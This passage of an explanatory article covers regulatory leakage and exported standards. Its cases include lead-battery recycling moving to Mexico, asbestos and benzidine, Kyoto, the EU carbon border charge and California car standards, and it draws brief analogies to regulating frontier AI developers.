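# Safety rules in a global industry: leakage, exported standards and trade measures, from CFCs to frontier AI

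## What leakage is and why it threatens safety rules

When a government forces an industry to use safer technology, part of the industry may move to countries that have not done the same. Economists call this leakage. One well-documented case is the recycling of lead-acid batteries, the kind that start most cars. In January 2009 the United States cut its limit on lead in outdoor air to a tenth of the old level, while Mexico kept its own limit at the old American level. In *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen found that American exports of used batteries to Mexico quadrupled by the end of 2014, and that production at Mexican recycling plants grew far faster than in similar industries. They also found that the share of newborns with low birthweight rose within two miles of those plants, compared with neighbourhoods slightly farther away.

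The United States had not banned battery recycling, and the firms could have stayed by using filters, electrostatic equipment and enclosed buildings to keep the lead in. Tanaka and colleagues cite an estimate that 14 American plants could together have met the new limit for $9.6 million a year, or less than $700,000 each. Avoiding that fairly modest cost was apparently reason enough to move much of the work south.

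### Rules that force a change of technology

A technology-forcing rule is a legal requirement that firms cannot meet with their current technology, so they must develop or adopt safer technology. American asbestos rules of the 1970s were technology-forcing. In 1972 the federal workplace-safety agency gave manufacturers four years to cut the dust in their plants from 5 million to 2 million fibres per cubic metre of air, and in 1975 it proposed a limit of 500,000. In response, the industry used studies to argue that the proposal was not feasible for 65% of the steps in making asbestos textiles, and that foreign competition would put many firms out of business.

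Castleman (1978), in *Industries Export Hazards*, gave one reason why such rules encourage firms to relocate. Many of the most hazardous plants were so old that exhaust fans would not make them safe. Their owners would have to redesign and rebuild them, and could consider doing so elsewhere.

Leakage is the rise in a harmful activity abroad caused by a rule that reduced it at home, and that causal link is hard to establish. Amatex, a Pennsylvania asbestos firm, closed a six-year-old yarn mill in 1973. In 1975 it brought in about 2 million pounds of asbestos textiles, roughly a quarter of all American imports, from two plants just across the Mexican border. But one of those plants had been running since 1969, before Congress passed the workplace-safety law, and lower wages may have drawn Amatex there with or without a dust limit. Castleman's import figures are more suggestive. Between 1970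 and 1976, American imports of asbestos textiles from Canada, Europe and Japan, which regulated asbestos, stayed at around 3 million pounds a year, while imports from Mexico, Taiwan and Brazil climbed from almost nothing to nearly 4.5 million. But wages also differed between the two groups of countries. The battery study is stronger evidence because it has a precise date for the new rule and compares battery recyclers with other Mexican plants that the rule did not affect.

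### The leakage rate

The leakage rate puts a number on the problem:

leakage rate = (rise in harm abroad caused by the rule) ÷ (fall in harm at home)

If a rule cuts 100 units of pollution at home and 15 units appear abroad as a result, the leakage rate is 15% and global pollution falls by 85 units. In general, the global reduction equals the home reduction multiplied by one minus the leakage rate. At 100%, the rule has only moved the pollution abroad. The rate can in principle exceed 100%. If a factory that emitted 100 units closes because of the rule, and a dirtier factory abroad takes over its orders and emits 130 units, total pollution rises by 30 units.

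The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' panel on climate science, used "carbon leakage" for the ratio, whereas Pirlot, in *Carbon Leakage and International Climate Change Law*, uses it for the rise in foreign emissions itself. Calling the rise "leakage" and the ratio the "leakage rate" is clearer. The IPCC also described a kind of leakage in which no factory moves. When some countries burn less fuel, the world price of fuel falls, and people elsewhere burn more.

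### Product rules and process rules

Whether a rule reaches foreign producers depends heavily on what it regulates. A product rule, such as a limit on pesticide residues in food, governs what firms sell in a market, wherever they made it. A process rule governs how firms make something, and normally binds only producers inside the country. Limits on what a factory may discharge into a river are process rules, and so were the American limits on asbestos dust and airborne lead.

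A product rule reaches foreign producers because it applies at the point of sale. A government can test imported fruit at the port and turn away any that fails, without inspecting farms abroad, so foreign growers who want to sell there have to comply. The rule also protects home producers from cheaper, non-complying rivals in their own market, and may even give them an advantage. In the 1993 article *Environmental Regulation and International Competitiveness*, Stewart mentions German complaints that Danish rules on recycling drinks containers made it hard to compete with Danish brewers in Denmark.

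Process rules lack this reach. A government has no authority over a factory in another state, and the goods often carry no trace of how they were made. The OECD's *Processes and Production Methods (PPMs)* (1997) gives the example of computer chips cleaned with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the solvents and refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer. The cleaning does its damage at the factory and does not change the chip's characteristics. So a country can forbid its own chipmakers to use CFCs and still import chips from firms that do.

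Much the same happened with benzidine, a chemical used to make dyes that gave workers bladder cancer. Castleman reports that by 1965 England had stopped making benzidine and was importing it. In the United States, the largest maker of benzidine dyes shut down, and imports from Romania, Poland and India rose. Then researchers found that the dyes themselves caused cancer, and in 1977 imports plunged. While the only known danger was in manufacturing, American buyers could leave it to foreign workers, but they couldn't avoid a danger in the dyes by importing them.

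Trade law may allow a country to refuse goods made by a process it forbids at home. The Veblen Institute, a think tank in Paris, reads a World Trade Organization (WTO) ruling on shrimp caught in ways that killed turtles as implying that such import bans can be legal. Stewart's view that they were "probably illegal" is now out of date. Stewart cited an earlier ruling, made in 1991 by a panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, against an American ban on Mexican tuna caught in ways that killed dolphins. IISD's *PPMs Are Back* describes a newer generation of trade measures built on process rules, and the WTO disputes they have provoked. Still, a process rule reaches foreigners only if the government adds a trade measure (a ban, licence or charge on imports or exports) and finds some way to learn what went on in the foreign plant.

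Stewart's other two limits have held up better. Even a lawful import ban protects home producers only in the home market, so they still face cheaper rivals everywhere else. The ban also cannot stop a multinational company from moving its operations abroad. He also doubted that countries would readily agree on common process rules. Everyone gains when product rules match, because goods then move more freely, but a country with lax process rules presumably likes the advantage they bring.

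Product rules also leave a gap, because they protect only the market that adopts them. About 15% of the pesticides that the United States exported in 1975 had been banned or never registered for use at home. Castleman describes one of them, leptophos, which an American company made solely for export. It injured farmers in Egypt and caused severe nerve damage in workers at the company's plant in Texas. Residues later turned up on Mexican tomatoes bound for the United States.

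### Where the harm lands

Leakage means something quite different depending on whether a harm is local or global. A local harm falls on people near the activity that causes it, while a global harm falls on people everywhere, no matter where the source is.

When a harm is local, as with airborne lead, leakage does not cancel the protection that the regulating country wanted for its own people. The concentration of lead in the air fell by about 44% around the American battery plants affected by the new limit, according to Tanaka and colleagues, and people living nearby benefited however many batteries went to Mexico. The harm fell on families near the Mexican plants, and mainly on poorer ones: the rise in low birthweight was concentrated among mothers in hospitals that serve people without social insurance. Castleman raised this serious question of justice in 1978, when he asked whether a poor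 community's consent to a dangerous factory excuses those who profit from offering it nothing better.

Leakage weakens a safety rule when the harm is global. A CFC molecule thins the same ozone layer whether it escapes in Ohio or in a country with no rule, so any emissions that move abroad cancel part of the regulating country's cut. The economist Scott Barrett wrote in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that leakage in effect penalises countries for acting alone. They bear the cost of the cut, lose some industry, and get less protection than the cut would otherwise provide. A dangerous AI system that anyone can reach over the internet would also be a global harm, since moving its developer abroad would leave people in the regulating country just as exposed. Many AI harms are local, though. A hiring program that discriminates hurts applicants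 where employers use it, and the government there can forbid employers to use it.

### When a little leakage is too much

The leakage rate adds harms together, which suits some dangers better than others. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that people's contributions to a common protection do not always add up. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates this with a city wall. Two builders put in efforts x₁ and x₂. In the case Varian calls total effort, the wall's strength depends on the sum x₁ + x₂, so an idle builder weakens it a little and a diligent one can make up for him. In the weakest-link case, the enemy climbs over at the lowest point, so only the worst stretch counts and protection is min(x₁, x₂).

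A total-effort harm depends on everyone's combined conduct, while a weakest-link harm depends on the least careful actor. Barrett puts ozone loss and climate change in the total-effort group because both depend on total emissions. His weakest-link examples are eradicating a disease, which fails if a single country fails, and defending against a biological attack, since a pathogen released anywhere could spread everywhere.

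Leakage of 15% leaves 85% of the benefit when the harm is of the total-effort kind. For a weakest-link harm it may leave nothing, because the activity has moved to the place where nobody is careful. Cases can fall between these two, depending on how likely a single unregulated actor is to do the damage. Suppose 100 laboratories each have some independent chance of causing a worldwide disaster, and a rule makes all of them safe except 15, which relocate and carry on as before. If each laboratory's chance is 1%, the rule cuts the risk of at least one disaster from about 63% to about 14%. If each laboratory's chance is 20%, the same rule cuts the risk only from near certainty to about 96%.

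Incentives differ too. In Varian's model, each party benefits if the protection holds and bears the cost of its own effort. When efforts add up, the party with the most to gain per unit of cost makes all the effort and the rest free-ride, but a committed country's effort still adds protection. When only the minimum counts, effort beyond the other party's adds no protection, so the party with the least to gain per unit of cost sets the level for everyone. Countries facing a weakest-link harm therefore have little reason to be stricter than the laxest among them, and good reason to get that country to raise its standards.

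Hirshleifer drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same structure. When each party can ruin the result, none can leave the work to the others, and voluntary effort tends to come closer to the ideal than when efforts add up. In Varian's model, this holds if the parties are exactly alike. If their costs differ, the party with the highest cost sets the level, and reliability gets worse as more parties join. Countries differ widely in what safety costs them and in how much they want it. Varian's model also leaves out relocation, while under leakage the strict country's rule pushes activity towards the lax one.

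Hirshleifer's third case is the "best shot", in which only the greatest single effort counts. Barrett's example is the polio vaccines, which researchers developed in the United States and health workers then used around the world. A technology-forcing rule may similarly benefit other countries, and so offset some leakage, if it leads firms to invent a safer method that others can copy cheaply. The usual calculation of the leakage rate can leave out this benefit, particularly if the copying comes years later.

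### What frontier AI development consists of

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They need skilled staff, very large collections of text and other data, and compute, which means the specialised chips that train and run a model and the data centres that house them. Training uses the compute to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well, and the weights are the finished product. A data centre is a large building that needs a lot of electricity, and a company cannot move one quickly, but it can build its next one in another country. Researchers can emigrate. Data and weights are files, which a company can copy across a border without shipping anything, and customers can use a model hosted on another continent.

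Many of the safety rules that governments might impose on such companies, such as rules on testing a model during training or protecting its weights from theft, are process rules. A customer using the finished system can't check whether the developer followed them, just as the buyer of a computer chip can't tell which solvent cleaned it. A government can also make product rules for the AI services sold in its market, but these come too late to prevent any harm that a model does before its developer offers it for sale. If the harm is global, and perhaps of the weakest-link kind, the effectiveness of a government's process rules depends a good deal on how easily the compute and the people could move to another country, and on what the government could do about it if they did.

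## How production moves abroad when one country tightens its rules

A new rule raises costs for the firms that must obey it, and the harmful activity can then grow abroad in four ways. A firm can move its plant to another country, or build its next one there. Foreign rivals can take its customers. Owners can sell equipment that no longer meets the rule to buyers in countries where it is still legal. And if domestic firms buy less of something traded on a world market, such as oil, its price falls and people elsewhere use more of it.

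### When a plant moves

An owner deciding whether to leave has to weigh the cost of complying against the cost of going. Suppose that compliance adds c to the cost of each tonne, that making a tonne abroad costs d more for other reasons (d is negative if wages are lower there), that shipping it back costs t, and that the new plant costs k per tonne over its life. Moving pays if

c > d + t + k

The term k explains why a plant may stay for years after a rule has made its location a poor one. The owner can't recover the money spent on the old plant, while a plant abroad would need fresh capital. Once the old plant wears out, the owner has to pay for a new one wherever it stands, so k no longer favours staying. A study that covers only the first few years after a rule may therefore miss much of the movement. A technology-forcing rule that requires a rebuild makes the owner pay for a new plant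 sooner.

Battery recycling shifted to Mexico after the United States tightened its lead limit in 2009. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that it may be a rare industry in which pollution control is expensive and both the input (old batteries) and the output (lead) are fairly easy to transport. The value added by Mexican battery recyclers, meaning their sales minus what they spent on inputs, grew by 62% between 2003 and 2008 and by 243% between 2008 and 2013. In the rest of the same metal sector, average growth fell from 78% in the first period to slightly below zero in the second.

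In the United States, five of the 15 plants running in 2007 had closed by the end of 2014, and output of lead from recycled batteries fell by 13%. But in June 2009 Johnson Controls, a car-parts maker that had built a recycling plant in Mexico in 2004, announced a new plant in the United States, the first there in 20 years. So the limit did not make American recycling unprofitable for everyone. It probably hurt older plants most, because cleaner technology costs more to install in them.

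The batteries went to Mexico partly because there were few other places they could legally go. The Basel Convention, a treaty on hazardous waste, in principle forbids its 188 members to trade such waste with non-members unless the two countries have a separate agreement. The United States had not ratified the treaty and had agreements only with Canada and Mexico. The treaty's trade restriction had therefore already narrowed the leakage to one poor country, but it did nothing to protect the people there.

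The rate of low birthweight near the Mexican plants rose by 2 percentage points, from a starting level of 9.5%, relative to neighbourhoods two to four miles away. Tanaka and colleagues found the whole effect in hospitals for people without social insurance, where the rate rose by 4.8 points from 12.8% and the average baby weighed 38.5 grams less. These effects are large compared with those in most research on pollution and infants. Nobody was systematically measuring lead in the air around the plants, so the evidence linking them to low birthweight is the timing and the distance. Both support the link, since the gap between near and far neighbourhoods opened in 2009, with no clear trend before that.

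### When foreign rivals take the customers

Home firms can lose customers to foreign rivals without anyone relocating, so this can happen quickly if those rivals have spare capacity. How much business home firms lose depends on how much compliance raises their prices, how much the product costs to ship, and how readily buyers switch.

It is easy to mismeasure how much strict rules move production abroad. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in about 130 manufacturing sectors from 1977 to 1986. The 20 sectors with the lowest pollution-control costs spent 0.12% of their value added on them, and the 20 with the highest spent 4.8%. Imports from Mexico were higher in the low-cost group, the opposite of what one would expect if rules drove production to poorer countries. Levinson and Taylor explain that Mexico had an advantage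 in labour-intensive industries, which are fairly clean, while Canada had an advantage in dirty industries based on natural resources. A comparison between sectors mostly reflects these older differences, not the effect of the rules.

Following the same sector over time avoids this problem, but if the dirtiest firms leave, those that remain have lower pollution costs on average, so the sector's measured costs fall just as its imports rise. To correct for this, Levinson and Taylor predicted each sector's costs from incomes and other industries' pollution in the states where it was located. These should affect how strictly a state regulates without directly affecting the sector's trade.

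Levinson and Taylor estimated that rising pollution costs added $14 million a year to the average sector's net imports (imports minus exports) from Mexico and $79 million to those from Canada, or about 10% of the growth in trade over the period. For the 20 sectors whose costs rose most, a simpler version of the calculation put the effect at about a quarter of trade growth with Mexico and about half of trade growth with Canada, though they warn against applying an average relationship to extreme cases. They also report that their predictors failed a standard statistical validity test. The effect stayed positive when they changed the predictors, which suggests that it exists, but its size is less certain.

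Even a perfect estimate of this kind would not give a leakage rate. *Pollution Havens* (2022) points out that studies of American net imports do not consider how or where foreign production and pollution changed. An extra tonne of imported steel could come from a mill that is cleaner or much dirtier than the mill whose steel it replaced.

### Why the dirtiest industries often stay

A common explanation for the modest effects in this research is that most firms spend too little on pollution control for it to matter. In *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, Ederington, Levinson and Minier tested that explanation against two others, using data on 382 American industries from 1978 to 1992. Pollution control costs were indeed small, equal to about 1% of what the average industry spent on materials. A 10% rise in these costs was associated with a rise in net imports of about 0.4%, which was statistically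 indistinguishable from zero.

The industries with the largest pollution costs seemed to react less to tighter rules than other industries, although they should have reacted most if small costs were the reason production stayed put. The difference largely disappeared once Ederington and colleagues allowed for how hard each industry was to move, which they measured by the cost of shipping its products, the capital tied up in its buildings, and how tightly its firms clustered together. Cement, for example, is hard to move because cement works are expensive and the product costs a lot to ship. In industries that were easy to move on all three measures, a 10% rise in pollution costs went with a 3.2% rise in net imports, eight times the response in industries that were hard to move. Capital tied up in buildings accounted for most of the difference, and was the only measure that clearly mattered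 when they tested all three together.

They also found support for their remaining explanation, that most American trade was with other rich countries, which had similar rules. The response to a 10% rise was about 2% in trade with countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and they found no significant effect in trade with members. This is hard to reconcile with Levinson and Taylor's result for Canada, an OECD member, where the response was at least as strong as in Mexico. Perhaps Canada's nearness and its existing capacity in dirty industries such as pulp made up for its stricter rules, but neither paper establishes whether they did.

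For anyone trying to predict leakage from a new rule, mobility therefore matters at least as much as cost.

### When old equipment goes abroad

Used cars show how equipment that a rich country no longer wants can move abroad. Mexico admitted used vehicles only for farming until August 2005, when it opened its market to vehicles 10 to 15 years old from the United States and Canada. Davis and Kahn (2008), in *International Trade in Used Durable Goods*, counted 2.45 million that crossed from the United States by July 2008. Mexico's decision triggered this trade, so the total does not measure leakage from an American rule.

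Average emissions of local pollutants per vehicle fell in both the United States and Mexico, because the used vehicles sent to Mexico were dirtier than the American average but cleaner than the Mexican one. In tests, the traded vehicles emitted nitrogen oxide at about 300 parts per million, compared with 239 for the American fleet and 311 for the Mexican fleet.

The exports can still raise total emissions, because Mexicans keep old vehicles going much longer. Among vehicles aged 10 to 30 years, about 12.2% were retired each year in the United States and 3.8% in Mexico. At those rates, an old vehicle lasts on average another eight years in the United States and another 26 in Mexico. Davis and Kahn also found that the exports hardly reduced the number of vehicles in the United States. The country exported about a million each year, but its registered fleet lost only 180,000 to 315,000 more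 vehicles of that age than before, so most of the exports would otherwise have been scrapped or had already left the register.

In an earlier version of *International Trade in Used Vehicles*, Davis and Kahn estimated that one year's exports of used vehicles to Mexico would add 67.7 million tons of carbon dioxide over the vehicles' remaining lives. They call this an illustration, and it is probably too high because it assumes that the Mexican buyers had caused no transport emissions before. The published version (2010) concludes more cautiously that the trade appears to have increased total lifetime emissions.

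One finding does point to an effect of regulation. Californian cars that later went to Mexico were four and a half times as likely as others of the same model and year to have failed the state's pollution test at least three times. Owners may well have sold their cars abroad once passing the test became too expensive, but Mexican buyers may also have been worse at spotting a bad car.

Whether a rule pushes old equipment abroad depends on what it makes expensive. Davis and Kahn argue that a stricter fuel-economy standard for new cars would reduce exports, because Americans would put off buying new cars and bid up the price of old ones. A higher petrol tax would increase exports, because large vehicles that use a lot of fuel would become less attractive at home than in Mexico. Transport costs also limit the trade. The oldest eligible cars crossed the border less often than ten-year-old ones,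 perhaps because they were not worth the cost of moving. Unlike a factory built abroad, this equipment starts out in the regulating country, so the government can ban its export or pay owners to scrap it.

### When fuel gets cheaper elsewhere

Cheaper fuel can raise emissions abroad even if no home firm loses a customer. Suppose that the regulating countries cut their oil use by a fixed amount. Let f be the share of the world's oil that everyone else uses. Let η be the percentage by which their use rises when the price falls by 1%, and σ the percentage by which oil producers cut output for the same fall. The price has to drop until extra use abroad and lower output together absorb the cut, which gives

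leakage rate = fη ÷ (fη + σ)

If the other countries use 70% of the oil, η is 0.5 and σ is 1, the leakage rate is about 26%. If producers barely respond, so that σ is 0.25, it is about 58%. The formula does not include compliance costs, transport costs or the mobility of factories. This kind of leakage is strong when there is a world market and producers keep selling as the price drops. It is weak for fuels that are difficult to transport. The same arithmetic would apply to AI chips. If chipmakers were selling everything they could make, σ would be near zero, and almost every chip that a rule kept home firms from buying would go to a buyer elsewhere.

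### What happened under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on greenhouse gases for most rich countries and none for poorer ones, which created conditions for leakage. In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2011) looked for it in the carbon content of trade, meaning the carbon dioxide emitted in making exported goods, including the parts and materials inside them. An earlier version of their research covered 38 countries and 12 sectors from 1995 to 2005. They started from a "gravity" equation, which predicts trade between two countries from features such as their size and distance, and examined what changed when one of the two took on a Kyoto limit.

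*Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* found that a binding emissions limit under the Kyoto Protocol raised the carbon emitted in making a country's imports from countries without limits by around 8%. The carbon emitted per dollar of those imports rose by about 3%. The method has to separate the treaty's effect from that of China's entry into the World Trade Organization in late 2001, which increased Chinese exports to countries with and without limits.

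The leakage rate is the rise in imported carbon divided by the cut in domestic emissions, so an 8% rise in imported carbon can correspond to different leakage rates. Suppose the treaty cuts a country's emissions by 5 units. If its imports from countries without limits contained 20 units of carbon, an 8% rise adds 1.6 units, and the leakage rate is 32%. If they contained only 5 units, the same rise adds 0.4 units, and the rate is 8%.

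Slides by Felbermayr (2018) report a starker result, that Kyoto reduced emissions inside the countries with limits but did not change their carbon footprints, which count the emissions from producing everything a country consumes. The analysis used membership of the International Criminal Court as a stand-in for Kyoto commitments, to separate the treaty's effect from the traits of countries that tend to join treaties. States that join one treaty often join others, and the court has nothing to do with carbon. Taken at face value, the result means that emissions from imports cancelled the whole cut. But slides are weak support for such a large claim, and failing to detect a change in footprints is weaker evidence than showing that there was none.

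### Why forecasts exceed measurements

The European Union's Emissions Trading System, which started in 2005, limits total emissions from power stations and heavy industry and makes firms hand in a permit for each tonne they emit. Two studies of the scheme found no leakage. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) compared European manufacturing trade before the scheme with trade in its early years. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) followed 1,122 multinational companies from 2007 to 2014, 261 of which had plants under the scheme, to see whether emissions shifted from their European sites to their sites elsewhere. This was a demanding test, because companies that already have plants on several continents should find shifting easiest.

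Economic models had predicted more leakage. In 2012 Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford compared a dozen models of climate policy in rich countries, which predicted leakage rates of 5% to 19%. Some forecasts are much higher, and Aichele and Felbermayr caution that such models are sensitive to their assumptions.

Part of the gap arises because the models include the extra fuel that other countries burn when its price falls, which studies of trade or company emissions mostly do not capture. Models also tend to give firms enough time to replace their plants, while the European studies cover less than ten years. And if a model treats capital as easier to move than it is, it will overestimate leakage from the industries that Ederington and colleagues found to be least mobile.

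Defenders of the forecasts reply that Europe never really tested them, because industry received most of its permits free and the price was low. The free permits could well have hidden some leakage, because under the European rules a plant that closed stopped receiving them, which made them partly a payment for staying. Without that rule, an owner could in principle have closed the plant, sold the permits and produced abroad, since a firm can sell a permit it received free and so emitting another tonne still costs it the market price. A permit also cost less than €10 for most of the period from 2012 to 2017, compared with around €100 at its peak in early 2023. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues themselves draw a conclusion only about modest differences in carbon prices.

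If free permits did hide leakage, it should be easier to find where firms received no such compensation, and to some extent it is. Levinson and Taylor, and Tanaka and colleagues, both found that production moved in cases where American manufacturers received nothing comparable. Yet most of the American industries with high pollution costs stayed, so a high carbon price without free permits would not necessarily drive heavy industry out of Europe. The European results are good evidence that a low price combined with compensation causes little leakage, but very weak evidence about the effect of an €80 price that firms have to pay in full.

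### How a border charge works

A border charge is a payment on imports equal to the cost a rule puts on home producers. Suppose a home steelmaker can deliver a tonne of steel for €600 and emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide making it. A foreign mill with the same emissions can deliver a tonne for €630. A cleaner foreign mill, which emits 1 tonne of carbon dioxide, can deliver it for €660. The home government then sets a carbon price of €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

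| | Home mill | Foreign mill | Cleaner foreign mill | Emissions from the cheapest steel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carbon price | €600 | €630 | €660 | 2 tonnes |
| Carbon price at home only | €760 | €630 | €660 | 2 tonnes |
| Carbon price and border charge | €760 | €790 | €740 | 1 tonne |

With only a domestic carbon price, the order goes to the ordinary foreign mill and total emissions stay the same, so the leakage rate is 100%. Adding the border charge shifts the order to the cleaner mill and halves emissions. The home mill still loses the order, but no longer because a competitor escaped the carbon price. If the ordinary foreign mill already paid €30 a tonne to its own government, its border charge would fall from €160 to €100 so that it didn't pay twice.

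### The European Union's border charge

The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, adopted in 2023, covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers only had to report emissions for the first two years, but became liable for charges on goods entering from 1 January 2026. A 2025 amendment exempts importers who bring in less than 50 tonnes of the covered goods a year, except for hydrogen and electricity. The exemption spares most small importers while keeping nearly all the emissions within the scheme.

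Importers have to buy certificates at a price that follows the European permit price. They need enough to cover the emissions from making the goods, minus adjustments for the free permits that European producers still receive and for any carbon price paid abroad. Importers who lack data from the foreign plant can use default values, which the European Commission sets high enough to encourage measurement.

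The allowance for free permits greatly reduces the charge in the early years. In 2026, European producers still receive free permits for 97.5% of a benchmark based on the cleanest plants in their industry. If the benchmark for the steel in the example were 1.5 tonnes, the ordinary foreign mill would need certificates for only about 0.54 tonnes and would pay €43 instead of €160. The cleaner mill would pay nothing. The free share falls to 51.5% in 2030, when the ordinary mill would pay about €98, and to zero in 2034.

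It is therefore too early to tell from the first year of charges whether the mechanism prevents leakage. Importers are incurring charges on 2026 imports, but sales of certificates do not begin until February 2027, and European producers still have nearly all their free permits. A fall in imports early in 2026 would also be weak evidence of the mechanism's effect, since importers had good reason to bring goods in before charges began in January.

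The EU's carbon border charge equalises costs inside Europe but does not protect European exporters in markets abroad. By 2034 a European steelmaker selling in Brazil will pay the full carbon price, while its rivals there may pay none. Refunding the carbon price on exports would solve this, but it would carry a greater risk of a challenge under trade law. In December 2025 the European Commission instead proposed a temporary fund to support affected producers.

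Another gap is in goods further down the supply chain. At the full carbon price, a European manufacturer would pay about €5 more for the 30 kilograms of the example steel in a washing machine, while an imported machine would carry no charge. That difference is negligible for a washing machine, but for machine tools or car parts that are mostly metal, the extra cost could decide where a company builds its next factory. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed extending the charge to about 180 products that contain a lot of steel or aluminium.

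Foreign producers can also send Europe the output of their cleanest plants and sell the rest elsewhere, which lowers the charge without lowering emissions. Europe's cuts also make fuel cheaper, and a charge on goods cannot stop other countries from burning it. This is one reason border charges reduced the average leakage rate only from 12% to 8% in the comparison by Böhringer and colleagues.

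## How California's car standards changed cars sold elsewhere

A strict product rule in a large market can do the opposite of leakage and make goods cleaner or safer in places that never adopted the rule. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel named the California effect, the spread of a strict standard from a large, rich market to its trading partners, after California's limits on car exhaust. Governments elsewhere may adopt the same rule, or manufacturers may decide to sell the complying product everywhere.

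### How California came to set its own standards

California began limiting exhaust from new cars in the 1960s, before the federal government did, because of the smog over Los Angeles. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own limits, so that carmakers would not have to build a different car for each state, but it made an exception for California. Senator George Murphy, a California Republican, had asked that "no roadblocks be put in its path". A federal judge recalled his plea in a 2026 decision, according to Random Lengths News' *Court Stops Trump’s EPA From Trying To Kill California’s Clean Air Regulations* (2026).

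To use the exception, California must first determine that its standards, taken together, protect people at least as well as the federal ones. It then asks the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver. The agency must grant the waiver unless it finds that California's determination was arbitrary, that the state does not need its own standards to deal with "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that the standards conflict with federal requirements, for instance by leaving carmakers too little time to develop the technology. The EPA has granted more than 50 waivers, according to Mondaq's *Clearing The Air*.

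Other states still cannot write their own limits, but since 1977 they have been able to adopt California's if they copy them exactly. More than a dozen have done so. A carmaker therefore faces at most two sets of standards in the United States, and can build "federal cars", "California cars" or both.

### Why exporters come to support the rule

Vogel's explanation for the spread starts with exporters. A carmaker that wants to sell in a large, strict market has to develop a cleaner car whatever its own government requires. A similar rule at home then costs it less than it costs rivals that do not export, because they would still have to develop the technology. An exporter may therefore support at home the kind of rule it opposed abroad, which gives environmental groups an ally within the industry.

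In the 1980s, German carmakers supported European emission limits strict enough to require catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases. They already fitted converters to the cars they sold in America. French and Italian makers of small cars, who sold little in the United States, resisted the limits.

At that time the German firms still sold cars without converters in Europe. If they had sold the cleaner version everywhere, European drivers would have had it without any new law. One obstacle was that leaded petrol, which most European filling stations still sold, ruins a converter. So exporters can help spread a rule through political support even when they have good reason to keep two designs.

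### One design or two

Suppose that a carmaker has decided to sell a safer design in a strict market, and also sells q cars in lax markets. It could sell the safer design there too, at an extra cost of c per car. Or it could keep making the old version for those buyers, which costs F for separate engineering, testing and tooling. It sells the safer design everywhere when

c × q < F

Suppose the safer design adds $200 to the cost of each car (c), the firm sells 1 million cars where the standard doesn't apply (q), and keeping two versions costs $300 million (F). Selling the safer design everywhere then costs an extra $200 million, which is $100 million less than keeping two versions. If q is 2 million instead, the extra cost is $400 million, so the firm keeps both versions. With these values of c and F, the two options cost the same when q is 1.5 million.

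The size of the strict market doesn't appear in this condition, but it affects whether the firm sells there at all. Let R be the firm's profit in the strict market after paying for the safer design there. The firm stays only if R is larger than the smaller of c × q and F, which is $200 million in the first example. A small market with an expensive rule may therefore simply lose suppliers. (Anu Bradford has set out further conditions in her work on European Union rules.)

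When another state adopts California's standard, the cars sold there no longer count toward q. In the second example, suppose that states buying 600,000 of the 2 million cars adopt the standard. Selling the safer design in the remaining lax markets then costs the firm only $280 million extra, so it sells that design everywhere, including in states that rejected the standard.

The cost c should also be net of whatever buyers will pay for the improvement. A catalytic converter gives its owner almost no benefit, since the cleaner air is shared by everyone. Better fuel economy saves the owner money, so it should spread more easily.

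### What Japan's subsidy did to American cars

Ito, Sallee and Smith (2026), in *Global Policy Spillovers*, measured how far a change made to cars for one market carries over to another. In 2009 Japan began paying people about $700 to $1,500, or 5% to 10% of the average price, to buy a new car whose fuel economy beat a target for its weight. Each model had to qualify on its own, so carmakers had a reason to improve particular models. A tax exemption replaced the subsidy in 2013 and kept the incentive in place until the end of the study period in 2019.

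Ito and colleagues compared 94 models that Japanese firms sold in both the United States and Japan with 42 that they sold in the United States but not in Japan. If firms redesigned cars for the subsidy and carried the changes over to the American versions, the models sold in both countries should have improved relative to the others. The two groups followed similar trends from 2003 to 2009, then diverged gradually, as one would expect when carmakers make major changes to a model only every few years. The subsidy raised the American fuel economy of the models sold in both countries by an estimated 8.65%, with an uncertainty range of roughly 3% to 14%.

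Both groups came from the same firms and sold in the same market, so a general improvement in those firms' engines would not explain the gap. The models sold in both countries were smaller on average, but the estimate is still about 7% when the analysis allows each body style, such as sedan or pickup, its own trend.

Ito and colleagues also checked American carmakers, which sell very few cars in Japan and so should not have been affected by the subsidy. They describe the effect on these firms as insignificant, but in the strictest of the three versions of the check, the American firms' models sold in both countries fell about 7% behind the others in fuel economy, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance. Something besides the subsidy may therefore have affected cars sold internationally. It seems to have worked in the opposite direction, and allowing for it raises the estimate for Japanese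 cars to between 10% and 15%. The finding that fuel economy improved still holds, but the size of the improvement is less certain than the main estimate suggests.

In Japan itself, the same models improved by 25.2%, so about a third of the gain carried over. The condition c × q < F is too simple here, because it treats the safer design as something a car either has or lacks, whereas a firm can improve fuel economy by a different amount in each country. Ito and colleagues instead give each model a fixed cost of the form

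fixed cost = A(j) + B(u) + g × j × u

where j and u are its fuel economy in Japan and the United States, and A and B are the separate costs of achieving each. They estimate that g is negative, which means that improving the Japanese version makes it cheaper to improve the American one. The firm then improves the American version until a further gain would cost more than it brings in, and it has no subsidy there to push it as far as in Japan.

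The carry-over was larger for models whose fuel economy had been similar in the two countries before 2009. It also appeared larger for models made mostly in one place, though that result is only borderline statistically significant. A firm would save most by sharing a design for these models.

### What the multipliers measure

The headline result of the Japanese study is a "spillover multiplier":

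multiplier = (CO₂ cut in Japan + CO₂ cut in the United States) ÷ CO₂ cut in Japan

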